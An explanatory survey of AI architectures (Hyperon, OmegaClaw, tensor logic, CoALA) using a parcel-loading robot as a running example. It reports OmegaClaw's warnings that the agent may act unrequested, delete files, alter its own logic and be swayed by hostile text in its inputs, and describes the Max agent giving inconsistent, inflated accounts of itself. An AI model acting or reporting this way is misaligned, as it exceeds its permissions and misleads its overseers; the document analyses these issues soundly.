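The loader can't be sure what most parcels contain, so it needs a logic that handles uncertainty. Hyperon's main one is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which gives statements a probability and a measure of confidence. Suppose the image network estimates an 80% chance that a parcel contains ceramics. Past deliveries show that 90% of parcels containing ceramics are fragile, compared with 10% of others. If nothing else is relevant, the chance that this parcel is fragile is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. PLN can reason forwards from the photograph to such a conclusion, or backwards from a question to the facts needed to answer it.

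The project also uses Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), developed by Pei Wang, who worked with Goertzel on Novamente. In NAL, each belief has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is. A confidence of c corresponds to an evidence weight of

w = c / (1 − c)

Suppose two warehouses have different beliefs about whether parcels in green wrapping are fragile. The first belief has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5, so its weight is 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1. The second is based on more parcels, most of which were sturdy. It has a frequency of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.8, so its weight is 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4.

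To combine the beliefs, NAL adds the weights and takes a weighted average of the frequencies:

- total weight = 1 + 4 = 5
- frequency = (1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.34
- confidence = 5 / (5 + 1) = 0.83

The result is much closer to the second belief, because that belief had four times as much evidence. The combined confidence is higher than either warehouse's, even though they disagreed, because confidence in NAL measures the amount of evidence and not how well it agrees. Someone still has to decide whether 0.34 is low enough to risk putting the tools on top, because NAL doesn't set that threshold.

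The calculation is valid only if the two beliefs rest on independent evidence. Suppose the second warehouse's report reaches the loader twice, once directly and once in a summary. Counting the two copies separately would give a weight of 8 and raise the confidence from 0.80 to 0.89, although the loader has learned nothing new. With ten copies, the confidence would be 0.98. To prevent this, the system has to record where each belief came from. This is harder if a language model writes the beliefs, since it might reword an old note and store it as a new observation.

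### Program search, attention and PRIMUS

Logic is less useful for inventing a procedure, so Goertzel's designs do that with MOSES, an evolutionary program search system. It starts with a small program, makes many variations, scores them and builds on the best. The loader could score each program by how many of last month's vans it would have filled without breaking the stacking rule. "Heaviest parcel first" might do fairly well, but "Put sturdy parcels on the floor, then fragile ones on top" would do better, and it works for the van with the books, tools, vase and lamp.

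All these methods need a way to choose which Atoms to work on, because a warehouse's Atomspace could hold millions. Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) gives each Atom a short-term and a long-term importance, and importance spreads along links. When the loader starts on a van, the van's four parcels become important, followed by whatever is linked to them, such as earlier parcels from the same sender. Atoms above a threshold form the system's working memory. When PLN or MOSES finds an Atom useful, that Atom's importance rises, and importance can also spread along any new links they create. Goertzel counts this two-way influence between attention and the other methods as synergy too.

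PRIMUS combines these parts and grew out of two earlier designs, CogPrime and PrimeAGI. Goertzel published a whitepaper on it in late 2025. According to MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), PRIMUS has two main loops. One pursues goals, using MetaMo to manage motives and SubRep to divide large tasks into smaller ones. The other runs in the background, looking for patterns and improving predictions. It includes WILLIAM, which finds patterns by compressing data.

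For the parcel loader, the goal-directed loop would start when the image network adds Atoms for the four parcels. Suppose the network can't tell whether the lamp is fragile because its box is plain. Importance spreads from the lamp to other parcels from the same shop. PLN finds that several of those broke and concludes that the lamp is probably fragile. It then looks for a loading order. This is easy with four parcels, but PLN could get stuck with twenty. MOSES could then search for a general loading procedure instead and store it in the Atomspace, where PLN could check whether it could ever put something on top of a fragile parcel.

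The robot arm then has to carry out the plan. Goertzel and colleagues want the arm's neural network to take the whole plan into account, rather than receive one instruction at a time from the symbolic part. The arm might then lay the tools flat because the lamp is going on top.

Meanwhile, the background loop might detect that many of the month's breakages came from one shop. It might also form a new concept, "parcels that can only go on top", which covers both fragile boxes and sturdy ones with rounded lids. Both PLN and MOSES could use the concept the next day.

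So far this example has covered only the design on paper. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* has no experiments. MEXC lists projects in games, biology, mathematics and social robotics that use Hyperon and PRIMUS, but gives no performance figures. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes* mention pilots that illustrate the design but give no scores. The older OpenCog project's GitHub page now lists its PLN and attention code among its abandoned components. Hyperon has its own versions, so the ideas are still being pursued, but years of work on the earlier code did not produce parts that its remaining developers wanted to maintain.

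### OmegaClaw: a language model with this memory and logic

OmegaClaw uses far less of the design. Its first developer was Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, the organisation Goertzel leads. It is an agent harness, a program that gives a language model memory, tools and a repeated cycle of acting and observing. A developer guide, *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, puts the main loop at about 200 lines of MeTTa. The agent receives a message, the language model chooses skills from a list, the program runs them, and the results go into the model's next prompt. By default, the agent can take up to 50 turns after a person's message. It then wakes every ten minutes, so it can continue working without a new request.

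OmegaClaw's skills include searching the web, running commands on the computer, and using NAL and PLN. Its memory has three tiers: working memory, long-term memory and the Atomspace. It can use language models from several companies, and ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core*, the project's code page, lists Anthropic's Claude as the default. ASI Alliance also advertises an auditable record of each proof.

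An OmegaClaw parcel loader could translate the two warehouses' reports into NAL beliefs, combine them with NAL and remember the result. But the language model decides when to use the logic and how to translate the reports into symbols. A mistranslated report, like a mislabelled photograph, would give the logic false premises. If the language model moves the arm without first using the logic, the stacking rule has no effect unless an engineer has put a checker between the model and the arm.

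ASI Alliance warns in its disclaimer that OmegaClaw may take actions its user did not request or anticipate, delete files and change its own operating logic. It also warns that hostile text in the data the agent reads could influence its behavior. It recommends running the agent in isolation with as few permissions as possible.

The best-known OmegaClaw agent is Max Botnick, which Goertzel's colleagues talk to on an internal chat server. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes giving Max a paper he had written with several language models about when honesty benefits an intelligent system. Max objected that the paper assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. As evidence, it cited an earlier exercise in which it had recorded seven beliefs about itself and failed to notice that some were exaggerated until a colleague challenged them.

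Goertzel agreed and revised the paper. The new version has a quantity θ, the share of hidden contradictions that an audit reveals. If θ is zero, no penalty for dishonesty can help, because the agent doesn't know there is anything to correct. So the audits must run on a schedule, whether or not the agent suspects a problem. A few days later, Max reported that it had written code for such audits.

Goertzel sees this as an agent connecting abstract mathematics to its own behaviour. The conversation is a striking demonstration, but it doesn't measure what Hyperon contributed, because nobody gave the same paper and notes to a language model without Hyperon. The objection might have come entirely from the language model. Max's figures were also inconsistent. It first reported that the colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but later reported two out of seven and used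 that figure to estimate θ as 0.286. According to the article's subtitle, Max reprogrammed itself, but Max wrote that the new code was not yet running in its main loop. Goertzel stresses that Max is not human-level AGI and makes only light use of Hyperon's reasoning.

In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel says an AI system "possesses" a goal if it would recreate the goal after someone deleted the explicit statement of it. He thinks OmegaClaw agents can possess goals in this sense, because a goal they are pursuing spreads through their long-term memory. If he is right, removing a bad goal from a loader would take more than deleting one Atom.

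### Adding one mechanism at a time

In August 2026 Goertzel proposed a way to get from OmegaClaw to something closer to PRIMUS. At the AGI-26 conference, he had met many people who were giving groups of AI agents a pile of research papers, including his, and telling them to build an AGI from it. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (the initials stand for recursive self-improvement and artificial superintelligence), he says he thinks the idea is promising but that doing everything at once won't work. He argues that a component that succeeds in a small test always needs a lot of adjustment before it is useful in practice, and that nobody can adjust dozens of them together.

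His alternative is a loop run by a group of OmegaClaw agents, which he calls a hive. The agents first take a broad set of tests to establish a baseline. They then pick one mechanism from the research literature, such as a new way of allocating attention, and write the code for it. They run the old and new versions under the same conditions, adjust the new one, and then promote it, set it aside for later or reject it before picking another mechanism. People answer questions when the agents get stuck, choose the overall direction and decide which risks are acceptable. Different teams can add mechanisms in different orders and borrow whatever works from each other.

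Goertzel proposes ten test environments, including a maze, a robot garden, a software project, a mathematics garden and a simulated society. He doesn't want a single AGI score, because developers would learn to game it and a gain in one ability can hide a loss in another. Some trials would measure whether a new mechanism immediately improves decisions. Others would give versions with and without the mechanism the same starting state and experiences, then compare how fast they learn and how much they forget.

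Goertzel suggests factorial tests to find out whether mechanisms help each other. With three mechanisms, the tests would cover the baseline, each mechanism alone, each pair, and all three together. Suppose the baseline loader fills 40 vans out of 100, adding logic raises this to 50, and adding program search instead raises it to 45. If the two gains added up, a loader with both would fill 55. If it fills 70, the extra 15 are evidence of synergy. If it fills 48, the two mechanisms are interfering with each other. This would test Goertzel's central idea much better than anything in the 2017 paper, because it measures what the combination achieves and not just whether the methods fail at different times.

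However, the number of versions to test doubles with each added mechanism. Goertzel lists ten component ideas for PRIMUS, so a complete test would need 1,024 versions. Twenty mechanisms would need more than a million. In practice, the agents could test only small groups of mechanisms.

Testing mechanisms one at a time is a problem if general intelligence appears only when many parts are in place. Goertzel considers whether twenty mechanisms together might perform far better than any nineteen. He replies that a worthwhile mechanism should still improve results on some tests on its own, even if it makes others slightly worse. Slow, careful reasoning, for example, should help with hard problems even if it delays easy decisions. This is plausible for reasoning, but less so for a mechanism that mainly coordinates others. Setting such a mechanism aside instead of rejecting it would reduce the risk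 of losing it, provided someone tests it again later.

The tests themselves also need to be checked. For each one, Goertzel wants engineers or agents to build the best specialised programs they can, to show that the task is neither trivial nor impossible. He would also enter deliberately bad agents, such as one that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result, and check that they score badly. Replacing one part of an agent with a perfect version can show what a test measures. If an agent that gets lost in a maze does well once it is given a perfect map, its own map was the problem.

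Some tests would stay hidden until the new code was final, which guards against memorisation. But Goertzel also expects the hives to build most of the environments, specialised programs and tests. Agents that share a language model could overlook a flaw when they build a new mechanism and again when they write the test meant to catch it. Max's inflated beliefs were discovered only because a person challenged them.

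The plan also doesn't compare OmegaClaw with an ordinary agent harness that has the same language model and budget, so it would show whether a mechanism improves OmegaClaw but not whether OmegaClaw is the better starting point. The teams would have to keep the language model fixed during each comparison, or they might credit a new mechanism with an improvement that came from a change in the model.

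When Goertzel published the plan, his team was trying out preliminary versions of the loop but did not yet have the set of tests, and he reported no measured gains. He called the idea a hypothesis and listed several ways it could fail. Progress could stall, or AI agents might remain too unreliable at writing code. The PRIMUS mechanisms might not help each other. The tests could be too expensive or too easy to game, and people might have to intervene as often as before. Goertzel argues that the method would at least make these failures measurable, and that a record of what didn't work could help the next team.

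## One mathematical language for logic and learning: tensor logic

In Hyperon, a MeTTa program can run a neural network but can't inspect it, because the network is written in another language. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has proposed tensor logic, a programming language that would remove this limitation by writing logical rules and neural networks as the same kind of equation. Groups that shared the language could still build very different systems.

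In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) argues that fields advance quickly once they find the right language, as physics did with calculus, and that AI hasn't found its own. LISP and Prolog, the older languages of symbolic AI, scale poorly and have little support for learning. Most AI programmers now use Python, which wasn't designed for AI. Libraries such as PyTorch add support for learning and fast hardware, but not for automated reasoning. Domingos thinks that systems combining neural and symbolic modules often have the shortcomings of both.

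### A rule as a product of two tables

Datalog is a simple logic language made up of facts and if-then rules. One of Domingos's examples is the rule that x is an aunt of z if x is a sister of some y and y is a parent of z:

Aunt(x, z) ← Sister(x, y), Parent(y, z)

Suppose Ann is a sister of Bob and Dan, Bob is a parent of Carl, and Dan is a parent of Eve. The Sister table has a row and a column for every person, with a 1 where the row's person is a sister of the column's person and a 0 elsewhere. The Parent table does the same for parents. To find out whether Ann is Carl's aunt, we take each person y, multiply the Sister entry for Ann and y by the Parent entry for y and Carl, and add up the results. Bob gives 1 × 1 = 1, Dan gives 1 × 0 = 0, and everyone else gives 0, so the total is 1.

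The multiplication does the work of "and", since the product is 1 only if both facts are true. The sum counts the people who link Ann to Carl. One link is enough, so a step function turns any positive total into 1. In tensor logic, the whole rule is

Aunt[x, z] = step(Sister[x, y] Parent[y, z])

Because the index y appears only on the right, the equation sums over y. Physicists and programmers call this Einstein summation, or einsum. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, so a relation between three things needs a three-dimensional tensor. The loader's stacking rule can be written in the same notation as Violation[y, x] = step(On[y, x] Fragile[x]), which lists every case of a parcel y resting on a fragile parcel x.

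Some rules have to be applied repeatedly. Suppose a one-way road leads from A to B and another from B to C. A place can reach another if there is a road between them, or if it can reach somewhere with a road to the other place. So the program starts with the table of roads, multiplies the current Reach table by the Road table, adds the result to Reach, and applies the step function:

```
  start         after round 1     round 2, before step
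    A B C           A B C             A B C
A   0 1 0       A   0 1 1         A   0 1 2
B   0 0 1       B   0 0 1         B   0 0 1
C   0 0 0       C   0 0 0         C   0 0 0
```

In the first round, the program derives that A can reach C. In the second, it finds the same route again, which makes the entry 2, and the step function turns it back into 1. Nothing has changed, so the program stops. Logicians call this procedure forward chaining.

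### Neural networks and probabilities in the same form

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a threshold. In tensor logic, this is written Y = step(W[i] X[i]). With Domingos's example weights of 0.2, 1.9, −0.7 and 3 and inputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 1.9 − 0.7 = 1.2, so the neuron outputs 1. The equation has the same form as the aunt rule, but the weights can be any numbers, and the network learns them from data.

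For a layer of neurons, each weight needs a second index to identify the neuron. Training also usually needs a smoother function than the step, because the step is flat almost everywhere and so doesn't show which way to adjust a weight. Domingos writes a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in about a dozen equations. The equations also use functions for normalising and joining tensors, which he counts as conveniences rather than additions to the language.

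Learning is simple to express because tensor logic has only one kind of statement. If Y is a product of several tensors, the derivative of Y with respect to one of them is the product of the others. So the program that computes how to adjust the weights is also a tensor logic program.

The same kind of sum also gives probabilities. In the PLN example, the loader calculated the chance that a parcel was fragile as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This is a sum over the possible contents, as the aunt rule is a sum over possible relatives, but without the step function.

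### Reasoning with embeddings

An embedding represents an object as a list of numbers. Domingos begins with random lists of D numbers, each scaled to length 1. To take the dot product of two lists, you multiply matching entries and add the results. The dot product of one of these scaled lists with itself is exactly 1, and for two different random lists it is usually close to 0.

To store a set of N parcels, the program adds their lists together. To check whether the vase is in the set, it takes the dot product of this total with the vase's list. The result is about 1 if the vase is there and about 0 if it isn't, with a random error whose standard deviation is √(N/D), where D is the number of entries in each list. The program treats anything above ½ as a yes. With 10 parcels and 1,000 numbers per list, the standard deviation is 0.1, so ½ is five standard deviations from both 0 and 1, and mistakes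 are extremely rare. With only 40 numbers per list, the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 16% of answers are wrong.

The program can store relations and rules in a similar way, so it can reason without unpacking them into ordinary tables. Errors could build up over a long chain of reasoning, so Domingos suggests regularly extracting the results, rounding them to 0 or 1, and embedding them again, after every rule if necessary.

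With learned embeddings, similar objects have similar lists. If the vase and the lamp have a dot product of 0.8, a fact about the vase also counts towards conclusions about the lamp, with a weight of 0.8. This is helpful for guessing what is fragile, but not for a rule that must hold without exception. Domingos therefore applies this function to each equation, where T is a "temperature":

σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

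He says that at temperature T = 0 conclusions about one object no longer carry over to others and the reasoning becomes purely deductive, while a higher T allows more analogy. Each rule can have its own temperature, so the loader could guess at fragility with a high T and enforce the stacking rule at T = 0.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't guarantee this. A similarity of 0.3 becomes 0.57 at T = 1, 0.95 at T = 0.1, and 1 as T approaches 0, so lowering the temperature turns a weak resemblance into a certainty. Moving the threshold to ½ would round the 0.3 down to 0 but still round the lamp's 0.8 up to 1. The method is safe only if the embeddings of different objects already have dot products close to 0.

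Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Exactness at Inference* that tensor logic can reproduce logical deduction exactly at T = 0 if the embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and a dot product of 0 with every other. But such embeddings carry no information about which objects are alike. Above T = 0, the deductions are approximate again. A programmer can choose guaranteed exactness for one rule and analogy for another, but can't have both in the same step.

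Domingos also says tensor logic is immune to hallucinations at a low enough temperature. Even with ideal embeddings, this means only that its conclusions follow from its facts and rules, which may be wrong.

### The three experiments

Domingos's paper has no experiments. In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) wrote the first open-source implementation and ran three experiments. They thank Domingos for his encouragement and feedback.

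The first was a larger version of the road example. It used 1,972 people from the Bible and 1,727 parent-child links, and repeated the ancestor rule until nothing changed. This took 74 rounds and produced 33,945 ancestor pairs. Every parent was in the ancestor table, another round added nothing, and nobody was their own ancestor. These checks confirm that the code works, but the mathematics already guaranteed the result. The run took 163 seconds. Multiplying two full tables of this size takes about 7.7 billion multiplications, almost all of them by zero. A program that followed the links would need far fewer steps.

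The second experiment tested whether learned relations can be chained. Shah and Zadrozny trained a small model on 245 facts linking capitals to countries and 245 linking countries to regions, such as Tokyo to Japan and Japan to Asia. The model learned an embedding for each place and a matrix for each relation. The training data contained no direct links between capitals and continents. To answer "Which continent is Tokyo in?", the program multiplied Tokyo's embedding by the two matrices in turn and looked for the closest match. Shah and Zadrozny list seven cities, all with correct answers, but give no score for the full set of 245.

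The third used FB15k-237, a standard test with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training facts. The model receives a fact with one entity missing and ranks every entity as a possible answer. Its score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer. If the correct answers to three questions come first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53.

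Here the model learned only the entities' embeddings. It built each relation's matrix from them with Domingos's formula, which multiplies the embeddings of the two entities in every known fact and adds up the results. The model scored 0.3068.

For comparison, Shah and Zadrozny cite about 0.29 for the 2013 embedding method TransE, 0.34 for the later RotatE, and 0.478 for the best recent method. *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) reports 0.317 for NeuralLP and 0.332 for AnyBURL, which both learn rules from the data. So tensor logic did about as well as fairly simple methods and much worse than the best.

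Small differences in score between papers mean little, however. NBFNet, a neural network that works on graphs, scores 0.511 in *Neural Structural Reasoner* but 0.392 in *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026). Researchers can also ask the questions differently. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026) rewrites questions about the first entity in a fact as questions about the second, in order to compare different kinds of method.

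Shah and Zadrozny then tested chaining on the same graph. They found cases where two links led from a to b to c and a third joined a directly to c. Before training, they removed 2,000 of these direct links, half for validation and half for the final test. The model then had to find c by multiplying the matrices for the first two links. The MRR was 0.3346.

This is higher than 0.3068, but the task was different. As Shah and Zadrozny point out, every question had a two-step path to the answer. The program was also told which two relations to chain. An ordinary database query following those two relations would always return c, though perhaps along with many other entities. Shah and Zadrozny don't report how well such a query would score, so the experiment shows that chaining works to some extent, but not that embeddings improve on a simple lookup.

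The experiments also leave out Domingos's most distinctive proposal, sound reasoning over embeddings. The first used exact tables without embeddings, and the other two used embeddings but didn't round the results between steps. Shah and Zadrozny say they wanted to check the construction, not to beat the best methods. They attribute the gap to features of those methods, such as attention and a learned search for paths, and leave open whether tensor logic could add these and stay interpretable.

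### Older languages and tensor networks

Researchers have tried for decades to combine logic with probability and learning. In 2006, Domingos and Matthew Richardson introduced Markov logic, which gives each rule a weight. All else being equal, a situation that breaks a rule of weight w once is e^w times less likely than one that doesn't. Calculating a probability exactly can require a sum over every possible situation. For 20 parcels, there are 380 statements of the form "x is on y", each true or false, which gives 2³⁸⁰ possible situations before any rules narrow them down. ProbLog calculates the probability that a logic program's conclusion is true, and DeepProbLog lets neural networks supply some of the probabilities.

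TensorLog (Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis, 2020) is even closer to tensor logic. It compiles certain logical queries into functions that standard neural-network software can run and train.

An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence used this history to attack Domingos's paper, writing that none of its claims appeared to be new. The reviewer listed TensorLog, Dyna (a 2005 language with a similar style of equation) and more than twenty other works, and said that AI had compiled the list. The objection is strong against the link between rules and tensors, which TensorLog had already implemented in working software. It is weaker against the idea of a complete language for AI with a single kind of statement, but nobody has shown that idea to be useful.

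In *Tensor logic*, a version prepared for the same journal, Domingos (2026) distinguishes tensor logic from the earlier Markov logic, which combines logic with probability. Tensor logic combines logic with embeddings, which he considers the main source of neural networks' power.

*A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues, 2026) presents a related approach and a Python library, tnreason. A tensor network is a large table expressed as many small linked ones. A conclusion follows from a set of premises if there are no cases where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and tnreason counts these cases by multiplying and summing the tables.

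Goessmann and colleagues' system uses propositional logic, which has no variables. The aunt rule, which can be written once for everyone in Datalog, therefore needs a separate statement for each combination of people. Even a 4 × 4 Sudoku takes 64 true-or-false statements and 64 constraints. Negation is easier, though, because the system represents true and false as two positions in a list, and "not" swaps them.

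A full count is often too slow. The alternative is to work on a few neighbouring tables at a time and pass on what they imply, much as a person fills in a Sudoku. Every conclusion reached this way follows from the premises, but the method can miss others that also follow.

The system can also combine strict rules with rules that have exceptions. In a small accounting example, exactly one of two accounts must be booked, and invoices with a certain feature usually go to the first account. The first rule held for all 20 invoices in the data and the second for 18. Four combinations of feature and accounts obey the first rule, and three of those also obey the second. The trained model gives each of these three a probability of 0.3 and the fourth 0.1, so the second rule holds 90% of the time, as in the data.

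The method made the first rule absolute because it found no exceptions. That is reasonable in accounting, but 20 examples are not many. If the first 20 lamps a parcel loader handled all happened to be sturdy, the same method could give a fragile lamp a probability of zero.

### What a common notation gives

With a common notation, the same hardware can run the rules and the network, and training can send corrections through both. The network's table of fragile parcels can go into the stacking rule without conversion. The notation can also help a compiler find a faster way to do a calculation. SPORES, a system on the reviewer's list, speeds up matrix calculations by translating them into database operations and back.

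But a common notation doesn't determine what the numbers mean, and neither does Hyperon's shared memory. Existing versions of einsum even differ in what they let programmers write. According to *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026), only some allow the same index to appear twice on one tensor. A rule would need this to look for places that can reach themselves, written Reach[x, x].

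Scale is another problem, because a full table of one relation between a million objects has a trillion entries. Domingos suggests leaving mostly empty tables to a database program and sending the rest to graphics chips. The reviewer points out that database researchers had already worked this out in detail. Domingos prefers to compress everything into embeddings and accept a small chance of error. But by his formula, keeping the standard deviation at 0.1 requires 100 dimensions per member of a stored set, so a set of a million objects would need embeddings with 100 million numbers each.

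Someone also has to find the rules. Domingos says training can do much of this, because one equation can represent any set of rules that link their tables in the same pattern. Breaking a large table into smaller ones can also produce new concepts. But the programmer still chooses the pattern, such as whether a rule has two steps or five. Shah and Zadrozny used fixed relations and left learning the structure to future work. An earlier system, differentiable ILP, learned rules by training with gradients and then extracting an ordinary logic program. Rocha and colleagues cite an example that was trained on the integers from 0 to 6 and worked on integers of any size.

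Finally, the exact version covers only Datalog, which has no functions. In Prolog, a programmer can write top(x) for "the parcel on top of x", then top(top(x)), and so on without limit. A fixed table can't have a row for every such expression. Domingos says handling functions would require adding unification, Prolog's method for matching expressions. He also argues that tensor logic can in principle compute anything a computer can, since it can express a recurrent neural network. That result assumes unlimited numerical precision, and it doesn't provide a practical way to write Prolog's rules as tensor equations.

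Even without functions, the tables cover only the objects already in them. When a new parcel arrives, every table that includes parcels needs another row or column. Rocha and colleagues warn that resizing the tables takes substantial computing resources and disrupts the fixed programs that make graphics chips fast. They suggest storing new objects in a separate memory, or extracting the rules and running them in an ordinary logic program.

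## One trained network with tools, and designs whose parts are all learned

In Soar, Hyperon and tensor logic, people decide in advance how the pieces of a system fit together, and they often write much of its knowledge too. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), thinks the history of AI is evidence against designing systems this way. His short essay has become the standard argument for large trained networks, although he thinks language models are the wrong approach.

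### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases his argument on four observations:

1. AI researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more and more computation to search and learning.

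His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. During a typical research project, the available computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like one of the only ways to improve performance. Over a slightly longer period, far more becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the rest.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same pattern 20 years later, but also learned from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

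He concludes that researchers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only the methods that can discover such things.

The pattern is real, but Sutton chose four fields where success is easy to score and examples or practice games are plentiful. A program can easily play millions of games of Go, but a robot can't practise on millions of real vases. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson only for problems that suit search and learning on very large amounts of data. Sutton also doesn't say how long "the long run" is, so if a hand-built system is still improving, he can always reply that it hasn't levelled off yet.

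What the lesson rules out is also less clear than it seems. It can't rule out combining search with learning, since Sutton recommends both, and people designed the way the Go programs combined them. It doesn't rule out all built-in structure either. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image.

Among the systems described so far, Sutton's criticism applies most clearly to TacAir-Soar, which has 8,000 handwritten rules. It applies less clearly to Soar's decision cycle, which contains no facts about aircraft or parcels but reflects a theory of how people think. Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think". The criticism doesn't seem to apply to MOSES, Hyperon's program search, because it gets better with more computation.

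The ban on stacking things on fragile parcels, by contrast, is a requirement that the van's owner imposes, much like a rule of chess. The chess programs that Sutton praises had the rules of chess built in. His argument is about how a system should find good moves, so it isn't a reason to make the system learn which moves are allowed.

### Loading the van with a language model

People have to write most of the rules that Soar needs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton, explains why a language model might not have this problem. In systems like Soar's ancestors, a rule replaces one string of symbols with another, for example XYZ → XWZ. A language model takes a text X and adds a continuation Y, so it acts like a rule X → XY, except that it gives many possible continuations and a probability for each. In effect, training on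 text produces an enormous collection of rules without anyone having to write them, but people can't read these rules.

Suppose the loader is now a language model that also accepts images. It receives photographs of the four parcels, along with the van's size and the stacking rule in plain English. It identifies the vase and the lamp as fragile itself, so it needs no separate image network. Then it reasons in text about what can go where, abandoning loads that won't fit and trying others, as Soar does in a substate.

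The model can also write a program. This Python function checks a loading order for a van with no place to spare, where every sturdy parcel has to go on the floor:

```
def fits(order):
    free_tops = 0
    for parcel in order:
        if parcel in sturdy:
            free_tops += 1     # put it on the floor
        elif free_tops > 0:
            free_tops -= 1     # put it on a sturdy parcel
        else:
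            return False       # nowhere to put it
    return True
```

Running it on all 24 orders gives the eight that work. Twenty parcels of different sizes and weights would have far too many orders to try, so the model could write down the constraints and call a solver. If the owner wants to be sure that "sturdy parcels first" never crushes anything, however many parcels there are, the model can write a formal proof and run a proof checker, which accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

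This system uses learning, logic and search, as a unified architecture would. But the trained network, rather than an engineer, determined the steps from photograph to label to program to solver for this van. The steps might be different for the next one.

That flexibility also allows mistakes. The model might mislabel the lamp, write a program that leaves out part of the rule, or skip the program because the answer looks obvious. As with OmegaClaw, enforcing the rule requires a separate checker.

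In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) argued that gradual improvements to language models would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though a language model might be an important component of one. He applied this argument to models that call other programs, as long as the language model is in charge. In his view, these models have very broad abilities, but only within the range of tasks that already appear on the internet.

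Language models have since proved new theorems, which counts against this. Goertzel could reply that theorem proving is a familiar kind of task, with plenty of examples online, and that the real test is a new kind of task. That would be reasonable, but he would be conceding that language models can now do much of what he listed as a weakness in 2023, including complex multi-step reasoning.

### Inside the agent harness

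A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. To load vans all day, it needs an agent harness, such as OmegaClaw. Sumers and colleagues describe the parts of a harness in their CoALA framework, which they based largely on Soar.

Working memory holds the current situation, such as the waiting parcels, their labels and the plan so far. Before each call, the harness selects what the model needs and writes it into the prompt. Afterwards it extracts the useful parts of the answer and stores them.

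Long-term memory has three parts, as in Soar. Episodic memory records what happened, such as Tuesday's broken lamp. Semantic memory holds facts, such as "This shop sends lamps in plain boxes." Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the harness's code. Only a little of this fits into a prompt, so the harness has to select what to include. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation in which language models played characters in a small game world, ranked memories by how recent, important and relevant they were. ACT-R's activation similarly ranks memories by past use and context.

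The tools are whatever the harness lets the model use, such as a search engine, a calculator, a solver or the robot arm. The model only writes a request. The harness carries it out and turns the result into text or an image for the next prompt. More and more harnesses connect to tools through common standards. SayCan, an early kitchen robot, gave its language model a fixed menu of 551 skills, such as "find the apple". Voyager, which played Minecraft, could add skills to its own menu. It wrote a short program for each new skill, tested it in the game, and saved it if it worked. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a skill for fighting zombies could use the skill for making a sword.

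The action cycle also resembles Soar's. The agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one, carries it out and observes the result. Many agents leave out some of these steps. ReAct, one of the simplest, reasons once and then acts, without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts compares alternatives, using ordinary code to track the branches and the language model to suggest and rate each step.

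A harness can also start helper agents, which are further calls to a language model with their own instructions and memory. One helper might examine photographs while another looks for loading orders and a third checks the plan for faults. Sumers and colleagues suggest treating helpers as parts of one agent, rather than as separate agents, if their prompts were designed for each other and are useless apart.

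The harness also sets the agent's permissions. In Sumers and colleagues' example of a shopping assistant, the agent can write to its record of customers' purchases but can only read the inventory and its own code. Similarly, a parcel loader could be allowed to record breakages but not to edit the stacking rule. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its procedures is much riskier than letting it save facts, because the agent could introduce bugs or get around what its designers intended.

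### What the framework leaves out of Soar

CoALA keeps Soar's memories and cycle but drops its handwritten rules and replaces its structured statements with text. It also loses some of the reliability of Soar's learning. When a Soar agent solves a problem in a substate, chunking saves the result automatically, whereas a CoALA agent has to choose to save it. A loading agent could therefore work out how to load the same van every morning and never record the answer.

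Soar also reaches an impasse when it lacks the knowledge it needs. A CoALA agent can reject all its proposals and try again, but its language model can still produce a plausible suggestion about a parcel it has no information on, and the framework doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the information is missing.

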